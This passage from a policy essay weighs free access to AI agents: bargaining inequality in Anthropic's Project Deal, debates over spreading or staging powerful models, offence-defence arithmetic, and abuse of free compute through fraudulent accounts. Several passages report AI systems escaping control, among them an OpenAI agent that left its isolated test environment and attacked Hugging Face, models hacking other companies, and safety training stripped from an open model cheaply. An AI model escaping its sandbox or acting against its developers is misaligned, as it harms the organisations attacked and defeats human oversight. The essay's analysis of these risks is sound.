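The two settings differ in how much judgement they leave to the user. A support worker gets a suggested reply to one customer's problem and can usually see whether it fits. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales may get several reasonable ideas, such as cutting prices or buying new stock, and has to choose one that suits the business. Mistakes also do more harm to someone already in difficulty.

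Agents could enlarge this difference, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a good business decision earns $100 and a bad one loses $50. An owner who chooses well 60% of the time gains an average of $40 per decision, while one who chooses well 20% of the time loses $20. If agents let each owner carry out ten such decisions instead of one, the first gains $400 on average and the second loses $200. The gap between them grows from $60 to $600, even though the agents work equally well for both.

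The Kenyan mentor only gave advice, and it ran on GPT-4, which is old by late-2026 standards. A newer agent might ask about the business's cash before recommending an expense, or refuse to buy stock that the owner couldn't afford to lose. That could help weaker businesses more than stronger ones. But Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect found in the call centre would survive a shift to agents that run whole workflows with little human input.

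Support from other people can help too. De Simone and colleagues (2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, where secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with guidance from teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students who did not take part. Students at all levels benefited, though girls and those with higher initial grades gained most. The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra lessons.

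Experience may widen the gap between early and late users. In Anthropic's March report, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and four when it also controlled for model, type of use and country. Anthropic used a Claude model to judge whether each conversation succeeded.

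This pattern could mean that people learn by using AI. If so, free access has a lasting benefit, because it lets people practise before they need an agent for something important. But early users may also have already been more skilled, and those who got poor results may have stopped using it. A company could tell these explanations apart by giving randomly chosen people free access first.

### When agents bargain for people

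In the trials above, one person could gain without another participant losing, but in bargaining, a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer by the same amount. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens in a real marketplace when people have agents of unequal quality.

The company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised items, made offers and agreed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They couldn't consult their owners once trading began.

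Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one run was real, an all-Opus run after which people exchanged the goods. Participants didn't know which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey.

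The real run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The mixed runs showed that the choice of model affected the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of deals | Opus users completed about two more each than Haiku users |
| Selling the same item | Opus earned $2.68 more on average |
| Buying the same item | Opus paid $2.45 less on average |
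| Perceived fairness (4 is even) | 4.05 for Opus deals, 4.06 for Haiku deals |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so these advantages were about 12% to 13% of the mean price. Some differences were much larger. One seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, but for $35 when Haiku asked for $40 and then accepted less.

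In the real run, participants bought and sold an average of 2.7 items each, worth about $116 altogether. By a rough calculation from the estimated price differences, someone with Haiku would have ended up about $14 worse off than with Opus on the same trades. Missed deals could have increased the loss.

People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, which is consistent with chance. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the usual test of significance. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but the disadvantage of having Haiku was not obvious to everyone.

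The bicycle's owner could compare $38 with $65 because Anthropic had sold the same bicycle several times. In an ordinary market, a seller sees only one price, so a poor deal is harder to spot. Free users may therefore be satisfied with an agent that regularly gets them poor deals, and a company can't rely on complaints to find out.

Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively did not significantly improve the price or the chance of a sale. This suggests that free users can't easily compensate for a weaker model with better instructions. However, in another bargaining study, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's characteristics and prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. If so, some people would still be at a disadvantage even if everyone had equally capable models.

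Project Deal has clear limits. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models and earns more when customers choose the stronger one. They traded cheap second-hand goods with colleagues, and some cared more about seeming friendly than getting the best price. Bargaining against a car dealer or an insurer could produce larger differences.

Simulations have produced similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had models play buyers and sellers of consumer products, and some got significantly better deals than others. Agents also sometimes overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable terms. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller a much greater advantage than making a good offer. A slow free agent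 could lose business in such a market even if it was as intelligent as a paid one.

### Why a better free agent may not help in a contest

Suppose a buyer and a seller both have Haiku agents. The estimates from Project Deal imply that the price rises by $2.68 if the seller switches to Opus, then falls by $2.45 if the buyer switches too. The price ends up 23 cents higher than at the start, and both people have a more expensive agent.

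They could still benefit if better agents found more or better trades. The deal counts in Project Deal offer little evidence of more trades. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of which mixed models, averaged 199. Opus users in the mixed runs may have made some of their extra deals at the expense of Haiku users. Stronger agents might still match people with things they value more, which the number of deals doesn't measure.

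A free tier can improve everyone's agent and still leave free users at a disadvantage in negotiations, where the outcome depends on how their agent compares with the other side's. If the free and paid models improve equally quickly each year, free users will complete more errands by themselves but may keep losing to subscribers in negotiations.

Wealthier people also have more reason to pay for a stronger agent. A 5% better price saves $10 on a $200 purchase and $2,500 on a $50,000 one, but the subscription costs the same. Even if everyone decided sensibly whether to upgrade, people with more to spend would be more likely to have the stronger agent.

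*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work for a second-hand sale between two people. It would do little for someone dealing with an airline or landlord, because the other side could insist on using its own agent. Fixed prices would protect customers more simply by removing the negotiation, although customers could then no longer bargain for a discount.

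Most errands, however, don't put people in competition with each other. One person getting a certificate doesn't stop another from getting one. Widely available agents could also compare prices and flag deceptive offers, which would help people who now lose out to companies with more time and information. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. Whether free access narrows inequality overall depends on how much people use agents for such tasks rather than to compete.

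### Is access to compute a matter of social justice?

O'Malley argues that access to compute could become a social justice issue if AI turns out to be as useful as its supporters hope and compute stays scarce. The intelligence people can apply to a problem would then depend on their own abilities and how much AI they can afford. People might use agents to manage their money or negotiate with the government over their benefits. Richer people could get more done, which would help them stay ahead.

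The case for free access is weaker if agents turn out to be a modest convenience, because unequal access would then be no more troubling than unequal access to a good calendar app. Falling prices could also weaken it by ending the shortage. The case is strongest where people need an agent to get something everyone is entitled to. If a benefits office redesigned its forms for agents and closed its counter, a person without an agent would lose access to a public service.

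Sharp and colleagues describe a related idea, universal basic agency, which treats an agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good. Primary goods are things people need whatever else they want from life, such as income and basic liberties. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, though some people could still have better ones or more of them. That standard suits a task like applying for a benefit, but it is less adequate for negotiations, where a useful agent can still lose to a better one.

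Sharp and colleagues also ask why agents should face a stricter standard than human experts. Societies already accept that some people can afford better lawyers and accountants than others. One possible answer is that a wealthy client could send thousands of agents to file claims or respond to a public consultation, while a lawyer can handle only so many cases. That is a reason to limit how many agents one person can use in such settings, as well as to give more people access.

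Another objection is that other needs come first. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, and a free agent is useless to them. Even one simple errand a day would cost about $55 a year at the prices used earlier. That is about 18 days' income for someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, before adjusting for differences in local prices. Most people that poor would surely rather have the money.

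This objection applies more to public spending than to commercial free tiers. If Meta stopped giving away Muse, the money it saved would not go to clinics or power lines. A government does have to choose between such uses, and the right choice depends on what its residents already have. In South Korea, where nearly everyone is online, an agent may be a reasonable addition to public services. A country where many villages have no reliable electricity would probably help more people by extending the grid.

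A benefit has yet to be shown in the South Korean case. At Meta's standard prices, ten errands a month would cost about $35 per person a year. If one user in ten claimed $350 a year in benefits they would otherwise miss, the extra benefits would equal the cost of the service. The state would then pay for both the agents and the benefits, but the benefits would go to people already legally entitled to them.

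## Whether wide access spreads power or danger

Some supporters of free access argue that spreading AI widely makes society safer, because no company, government or AI system can then dominate everyone else. Critics reply that some AI abilities let one person harm millions, so companies should release their strongest models in stages. Both sides are mainly concerned with systems far more capable than an agent that books train tickets, but the dispute already affects which models people can use.

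### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg made the case for wide access in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values differ, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
2. If a few people, companies, governments or AI systems hold superintelligence, everyone else will fare worse.
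3. People with competing interests check one another when all of them have capable AI.
4. Defenders, such as the police and the military, will have more compute than attackers and sometimes better models.
5. The safest course is therefore to give superintelligence to everyone and restrict it only when truly necessary.

Two thought experiments support the third premise. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects that courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses first.

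The first premise is plausible but doesn't rule out every central restriction. People disagree about schools and taxes, but almost everyone opposes releasing a deadly virus, so a company can refuse to help with that without imposing a whole set of values. Zuckerberg himself accepts some legal and safety limits.

The lawyer example also depends on a judge both sides must obey. Without a court, two people with equally capable agents might harm each other more effectively. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on checks and balances for AI, therefore combines competition between public, private and open-source AI with central institutions, including oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

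Some critics focus on Zuckerberg's motives. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quotes Dave Lee of Bloomberg, who says Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Meta's commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the premises false.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also links wide access to safety. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that the future is safer if power is widely spread, so that more of the world can help build resilience. They use "resilience" to mean the organisations and systems that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws.

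Altman has also argued against building one dominant AI. In Cheeky Pint's October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he discussed the growing use of large groups of agents. Michael Parekh's newsletter quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly superior system. Altman reasons that society is robust because many people collaborate and keep one another in check.

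OpenAI and Zuckerberg disagree about speed. Zuckerberg warns that the United States could lose its lead if American models are delayed by even a month, though he would accept longer delays if the lead were larger. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow development when safety work falls behind. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) adds that OpenAI may at times have to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

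On 30 November OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, and the limits could rise over time. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless someone outside the company can decide that the safeguards have failed.

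In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a single AI built by the most trustworthy people with a messy world of many AIs. He argues that history favours the second, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict access. But several competing companies could instead each release models in stages, and *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a reply to Zuckerberg, lists independent audits, liability for harm and regulation of high-risk uses as further alternatives.

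### When one person can harm many

Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg has no answer to harms that society cannot learn from and then correct, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. A balance of power might deter a company from attacking a rival, but it does little to deter someone who doesn't care about retaliation.

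The size of the user base matters here. Suppose *n* people have a dangerous capability, each tries to cause a catastrophe with probability *q*, and defenders stop a share *s* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − [1 − *q*(1 − *s*)]ⁿ

If one in 100 million people tried to cause a catastrophe, a billion users would make about ten attempts. If defenders stopped 99% of them, which would be an excellent rate for ordinary fraud, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 10%. They would have to stop 99.9% to bring it down to 1%.

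Zuckerberg in effect replies that *q* is very small. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. That record is reassuring, but the difficulty of the work may also have stopped people, and a capable agent could reduce that difficulty. Zuckerberg would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments and change course if harmful examples appeared, but waiting for examples is reasonable only if the first ones do little harm.

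In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that technology that mainly helps defenders should be widely available, while technology that gives attackers a catastrophic advantage should not. They argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, because cures take time and an attacker needs only one weakness that defenders missed. Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

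Other critics doubt that people will control the agents at all, and an agent that ignores its user can't act as that user's check on others. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, pointed to at least three recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies. He called on governments to help pause advanced AI development (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

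Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will adopt only agents they can trust, so mass adoption would show that companies had solved alignment, the problem of making agents share their users' goals. Adoption is weaker evidence than this suggests. In Project Deal, most people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were getting worse prices. Watching an agent run everyday errands also tells users little about how it would behave in a rare situation where it could do great harm.

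### Why Anthropic and OpenAI held models back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. An attacker could have used the same ability to break in, and early access gave the firms time to fix the flaws.

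In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI also paused some internal uses until it had tightened security, Platformer reports. Altman said the company needed more time to release Astra safely. OpenAI has since released the model.

Anthropic gave different reasons for a delay in November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Holding a model back from the public does little good if criminals can steal it or if it escapes its developer's control.

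### Attack against defence

The offence-defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders must each invest to succeed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that asking how AI will shift this balance is more useful than asking which side is ahead. AI's effect on the balance may change as the technology improves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses 2019 work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who showed that when both sides invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later.

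A simple model shows how. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them. If defenders repair a share *p* of the flaws they find, attackers are left with

1,000 × *x*(1 − *px*)

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders repair all they find | Left if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
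| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 |

If defenders repair everything they find, better AI first makes the program less secure and then much more secure. Zuckerberg could therefore be right about the long run even if his policy causes serious harm before then. If defenders repair only half, the program keeps getting less secure as AI improves. Small hospitals and town councils may be in this position because they lack the staff to install updates. Even the ten flaws in the last row could be enough for a determined attacker.

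*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared firms that had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported vulnerabilities as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. Attackers therefore don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures.

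These results support giving defenders a head start, but they don't show what would have happened if everyone had received Mythos on the same day. The firms were also large and had the resources to make repairs quickly. Mosk notes that the restricted release left firms in other countries with less secure software, which is a drawback of limiting access.

Defense against cyberattacks is central to the case for wider access. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access because a handful of technology firms can't check every water company's software. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which used widely available open models to repair weaknesses after a security incident. But Platformer reports that the attack came from an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. The incident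 shows that defenders need good models and that developers can lose control of their own.

Biology is less favourable to defenders, because vaccinating people is harder than updating software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Releasing cyber tools to everyone after a few months could therefore make sense even if doing the same with virus-design tools did not.

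### Does one agent each create a balance?

Even if everyone has an agent, some people can run thousands. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. One agent running without pause would need about 100 years to do that much work.

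A free agent can't run continuously either. If it wrote 50 tokens a second, and output made up 0.9% of its tokens as in the OpenClaw tasks described earlier, it would use up Muse's weekly allowance in about five hours. At five hours a week, one agent would need more than 3,000 years to complete 880,000 agent-hours.

The comparison leaves out several things. OpenAI used an internal model, so a weaker free agent might never solve the problem. But the 10,000 agents probably repeated some of one another's work, so a single agent might have needed fewer hours. Better models could also cut the time sharply. Expert guidance matters too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, though OpenAI denies having seen it. Once OpenAI published the proof, anyone could use it without running an agent.

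People can also combine their capacity. Ten thousand users who each contributed 88 hours would match OpenAI's total if they had equally good agents and could coordinate them. A company can coordinate its agents with a single decision, while the public would need something like a cooperative or a research programme.

Altman's trillion AIs, shared equally, would come to about 120 for each person on Earth. Zuckerberg instead proposes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more compute. An auction allocates compute partly by need and partly by wealth, so a rich company could outbid thousands of households.

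Zuckerberg also describes a way in which the balance could fail completely. He suggests that an AI that improves itself could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same compute. If nobody else had that improvement, a system with just under 1% of the world's compute would match everyone else combined:

0.0099 × 100 ≈ 0.99

His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to devote most of their compute to people's own goals. But at that ratio, even 99% of their compute would barely be enough. In addition, either the companies would have to pass the improvements on to people's agents quickly, or several rival systems would have to improve at about the same rate.

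Agents also need to be independent to act as checks, so a trillion agents that run on a few models could provide only a few independent checks. If ten independent checkers each miss a fault 10% of the time, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases, but ten copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it 10% of the time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, and warns that a failure at one provider could affect many companies at once.

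### Access a provider can withdraw

The provider of a free agent can withdraw people's access to it, and the same would be true of universal basic compute if the issuer kept the chips. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes this objection to Zuckerberg, arguing that "access is not power".

Countries face the same problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the strongest AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a country can lose that access. A government that builds its defences around a foreign model gives some power over its security to the supplier or the supplier's government.

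An open-weight model gives users more lasting control, because nobody can remotely remove a copy they have downloaded. When Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a new open model that runs on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company also promised to release the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

| | Agent on a provider's servers | Open-weight model on the user's hardware |
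|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw it? | The provider, or a government that orders it to | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Who can detect and stop misuse? | The provider | Often nobody |
| Who repairs a flaw in the model? | The provider, for everyone at once | Each user has to install a new version |
| What limits its capacity? | The quota or the user's budget | The user's hardware |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other benefits of open weights. Outsiders can examine the models, researchers can study safety with them, and companies beyond a few powerful countries can build on them. Chan and Ortutay quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But Lane wants support for it beyond Meta, because he argues that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems.

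Open models are harder to oversee. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open Meta model, with less than $200 of compute. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model through its provider's customisation service. A provider can shut down such a service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

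Open models also limit how long a staged release can protect anyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts them only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A company that withholds a dangerous ability may therefore delay its spread by less than a year unless open developers withhold it too. In 2024 a US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that governments consider such restrictions a strong safeguard but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

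### A head start, then wider access

Several proposals combine wide access with temporary limits. The simplest is to let defenders use a model first. Zuckerberg supports a version in which companies would give the government unfinished versions of new models so engineers could strengthen critical systems before public release. The main disagreement is then whether the public should wait if the repairs take longer than expected.

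Restricting one model gives only a short head start if its rivals are close behind and don't restrict theirs. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April and that, on 30 April, the UK AI Security Institute published results for another company's model. It scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. Companies could agree on a common waiting period, but they would need to ensure it isn't used to keep out competitors.

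A second approach is to widen access as protections improve. A provider could let everyone use an agent for forms and bookings while limiting advanced hacking or virology to vetted users. This would keep most of the benefits of a free tier, since few people need those abilities. It works only if the provider can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones and there are clear rules for when a restriction ends.

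Investing in resilience reduces the harm when restrictions fail. Altman suggests building defences that work against many pathogens and using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Better ventilation, for example, helps against an airborne virus whether it came from a laboratory or from nature. Such measures are useful under either view, but someone has to pay for them before a disaster, and users of a free agent have little reason to do so.

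### What each side would have to show

Zuckerberg would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers in each dangerous field, including during the period before defenders have fixed their weaknesses. In cybersecurity, a fair test would measure successful attacks on small organisations as well as large software firms after a wide release. He would also need evidence that agents reliably do what their users tell them to, and that people with one agent each can still keep a company with thousands in check. For pandemics, he would have to show either that capable agents add little to an attacker's chances of success or that society can stop almost every attempt.

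Supporters of staged release would have to show that the models they restrict make serious harm substantially easier and that the delay leads to actual repairs. They would also have to explain how to stop the group with early access from becoming a permanent elite. It would help if companies published their criteria, accepted outside review and set a date on which each restriction lapses unless they justify it again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because the outcome depends on whether people can hold its controllers to account.

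The current evidence supports giving defenders a short head start in cybersecurity and taking greater caution in biology. It gives little reason to withhold ordinary agents from the public, since everyday tasks such as filling in a benefits form don't require an agent that can design a virus.

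## Misuse of free capacity and the checks on accounts

Even a small charge makes criminals pay for each attempt and creates a payment record linking the account to a bank customer whom the police could trace. Free access removes both obstacles. Providers can partly make up for this by checking phone numbers, identity documents or behaviour, but honest users then have to pass the same checks.

### When an attack pays

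Someone who cares only about money will attempt an attack if

*pG* > *c* + *qL*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *c* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the resulting loss, such as a fine or a prison sentence.

Suppose a scammer's agent advertises a flat that doesn't exist, answers questions about it and asks for a $500 deposit. If one person in 10,000 pays, each conversation brings in five cents on average. At *DecisionBench*'s figure of 15 cents per errand, the scammer loses ten cents per conversation on average and would have to fool one person in 3,333 to break even. With a free agent, 100,000 conversations bring in $5,000, less the expected penalty.

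Email spam shows how low the success rate can be when attempts cost almost nothing. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email.

Replying to people takes a scammer more effort than sending the first message. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that an implausible email saves scammers time because only the most gullible people answer it. An agent that handles replies for free makes this filter unnecessary. The scammer can write a believable message and pursue everyone who responds.

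Price matters much less when the expected gain is large. A gang with a 1% chance of a $1 million ransom expects $10,000 per attempt, so a $100 charge for an agent would hardly deter it. Free access therefore mainly encourages misuse in bulk, such as scams, spam and theft of the computing power itself.

Cheap open-weight models reduce the effect further. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. Muse's free weekly allowance is also 100 million tokens, so a criminal who switched from DeepSeek to one free Muse account would save about a dollar a week, though thousands of free accounts would save much more.

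Payment records don't always identify the attacker either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the payment record identified one of their victims.

### How free computers attracted cryptocurrency miners

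Free cloud computing had a similar problem several years earlier. Many developer services offer continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests a program on a temporary machine whenever someone changes the code. Some gave away a monthly allowance of machine time, and criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency by running calculations that earn digital coins.

The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* names ten affected services, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure. When an account ran out of free credit, the gangs opened another. At Sourcehut, a small service, miners submitted huge numbers of jobs from dozens of accounts and left ordinary users waiting in long queues. An engineer at CodeShip said that some miners even paid its small fees, because renting the machines directly cost much more.

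Cryptomining on free accounts would lose money if the miners had to pay full price for the computing. The security company Sysdig investigated a group it called PURPLEURCHIN, which used more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, estimates that earning $137 would take several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's resources at retail prices, or about $750 of computing for every dollar earned.

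*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a later investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that the operation was much larger, with more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

The services responded in different ways:

| Service | Response | Effect on honest users |
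|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Required a project's maintainers to approve automated jobs from first-time contributors | Some waited for approval |
| GitLab | Required a payment card from new free users, then added quotas for public projects | People without a card lost the free machines |
| Microsoft Azure | Stopped free grants of machine time to open-source projects | Projects had to go elsewhere |
| Sourcehut and TravisCI | Announced plans to end free continuous integration | Users had to pay or leave |
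| Heroku | Ended its free plans | The cheapest computing plan cost $7 a month |

GitHub had another reason to act, because miners were submitting code to other people's projects so that GitHub's machines would run it. GitHub (2021) acknowledged that a resulting block could affect the project owners' legitimate work and accounts.

Heroku said its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of its free plans, and it began to close the plans in November 2022. The closure affected users of Nightscout, a program that lets people with diabetes and their families monitor blood glucose remotely. Heroku hosted Nightscout for more than 20,000 people, most of them on free plans. Heroku promised programmes for students and nonprofits, and credits for some open-source projects, but these required an application.

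Volunteer services were vulnerable too. *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2* announces limits on free machines at freedesktop.org, which hosts open-source projects. Cryptocurrency miners had tried to use the machines in June 2022 and compromised all of them in March 2023.

AI capacity could be a more attractive target because it is easier to turn into money. A miner used $750 of computing to earn a dollar, while someone who resold tokens at a tenth of their normal price would use $10 worth to earn the same amount. But an agent like Muse is harder to resell than plain access to a model, since customers would have to send their jobs through somebody else's account.

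### Duplicate accounts on AI services

The 2026 disputes over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, suggest that a market for resold AI access already exists. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse rivals of distilling theirs without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced any account it lost.

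Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which an ordinary person could reach within a few months, so a limit on each account would have missed much of the activity. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts. For DeepSeek, these included identical requests, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, so payment records helped to connect the accounts.

Fraudsters most often got accounts through Anthropic's programmes for education, security research and startups, which exist to widen access. Anthropic has since tightened the checks on these programmes. Genuine students and small companies now have to provide more proof of who they are because fraudsters posed as them.

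The figures come from a company that competes with the three it accuses, none of which had responded when TechInformed published its report. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear where theft ended and standard industry practice began. OpenAI also alleged to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Accounts opened under false identities are evidence that the checks failed, whether or not distillation is legal.

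### What the threat reports show

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that open accounts in bulk to exploit free credits. One group linked to China tried to use a program that registered for premium AI accounts and immediately cancelled them. Another used software that pooled accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google concludes that such groups use trial offers to subsidise their operations.

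The same report describes criminals who planned a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw. Google is highly confident that they used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Most malicious users, though, did what ordinary users do, such as researching a subject or fixing a technical problem, so they are hard to identify from a single request.

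Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud people. In another, a suspected member of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third, a single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks.

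Anthropic says sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its examples support this, but the company selected them because they were new or notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. They are also weak evidence about free access, because a government contractor or an extortion gang can afford a subscription, and charging would probably not have stopped these attackers.

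### The $168 network test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published test results that show what a much more capable attacker costs to run. The institute had OpenAI's models try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

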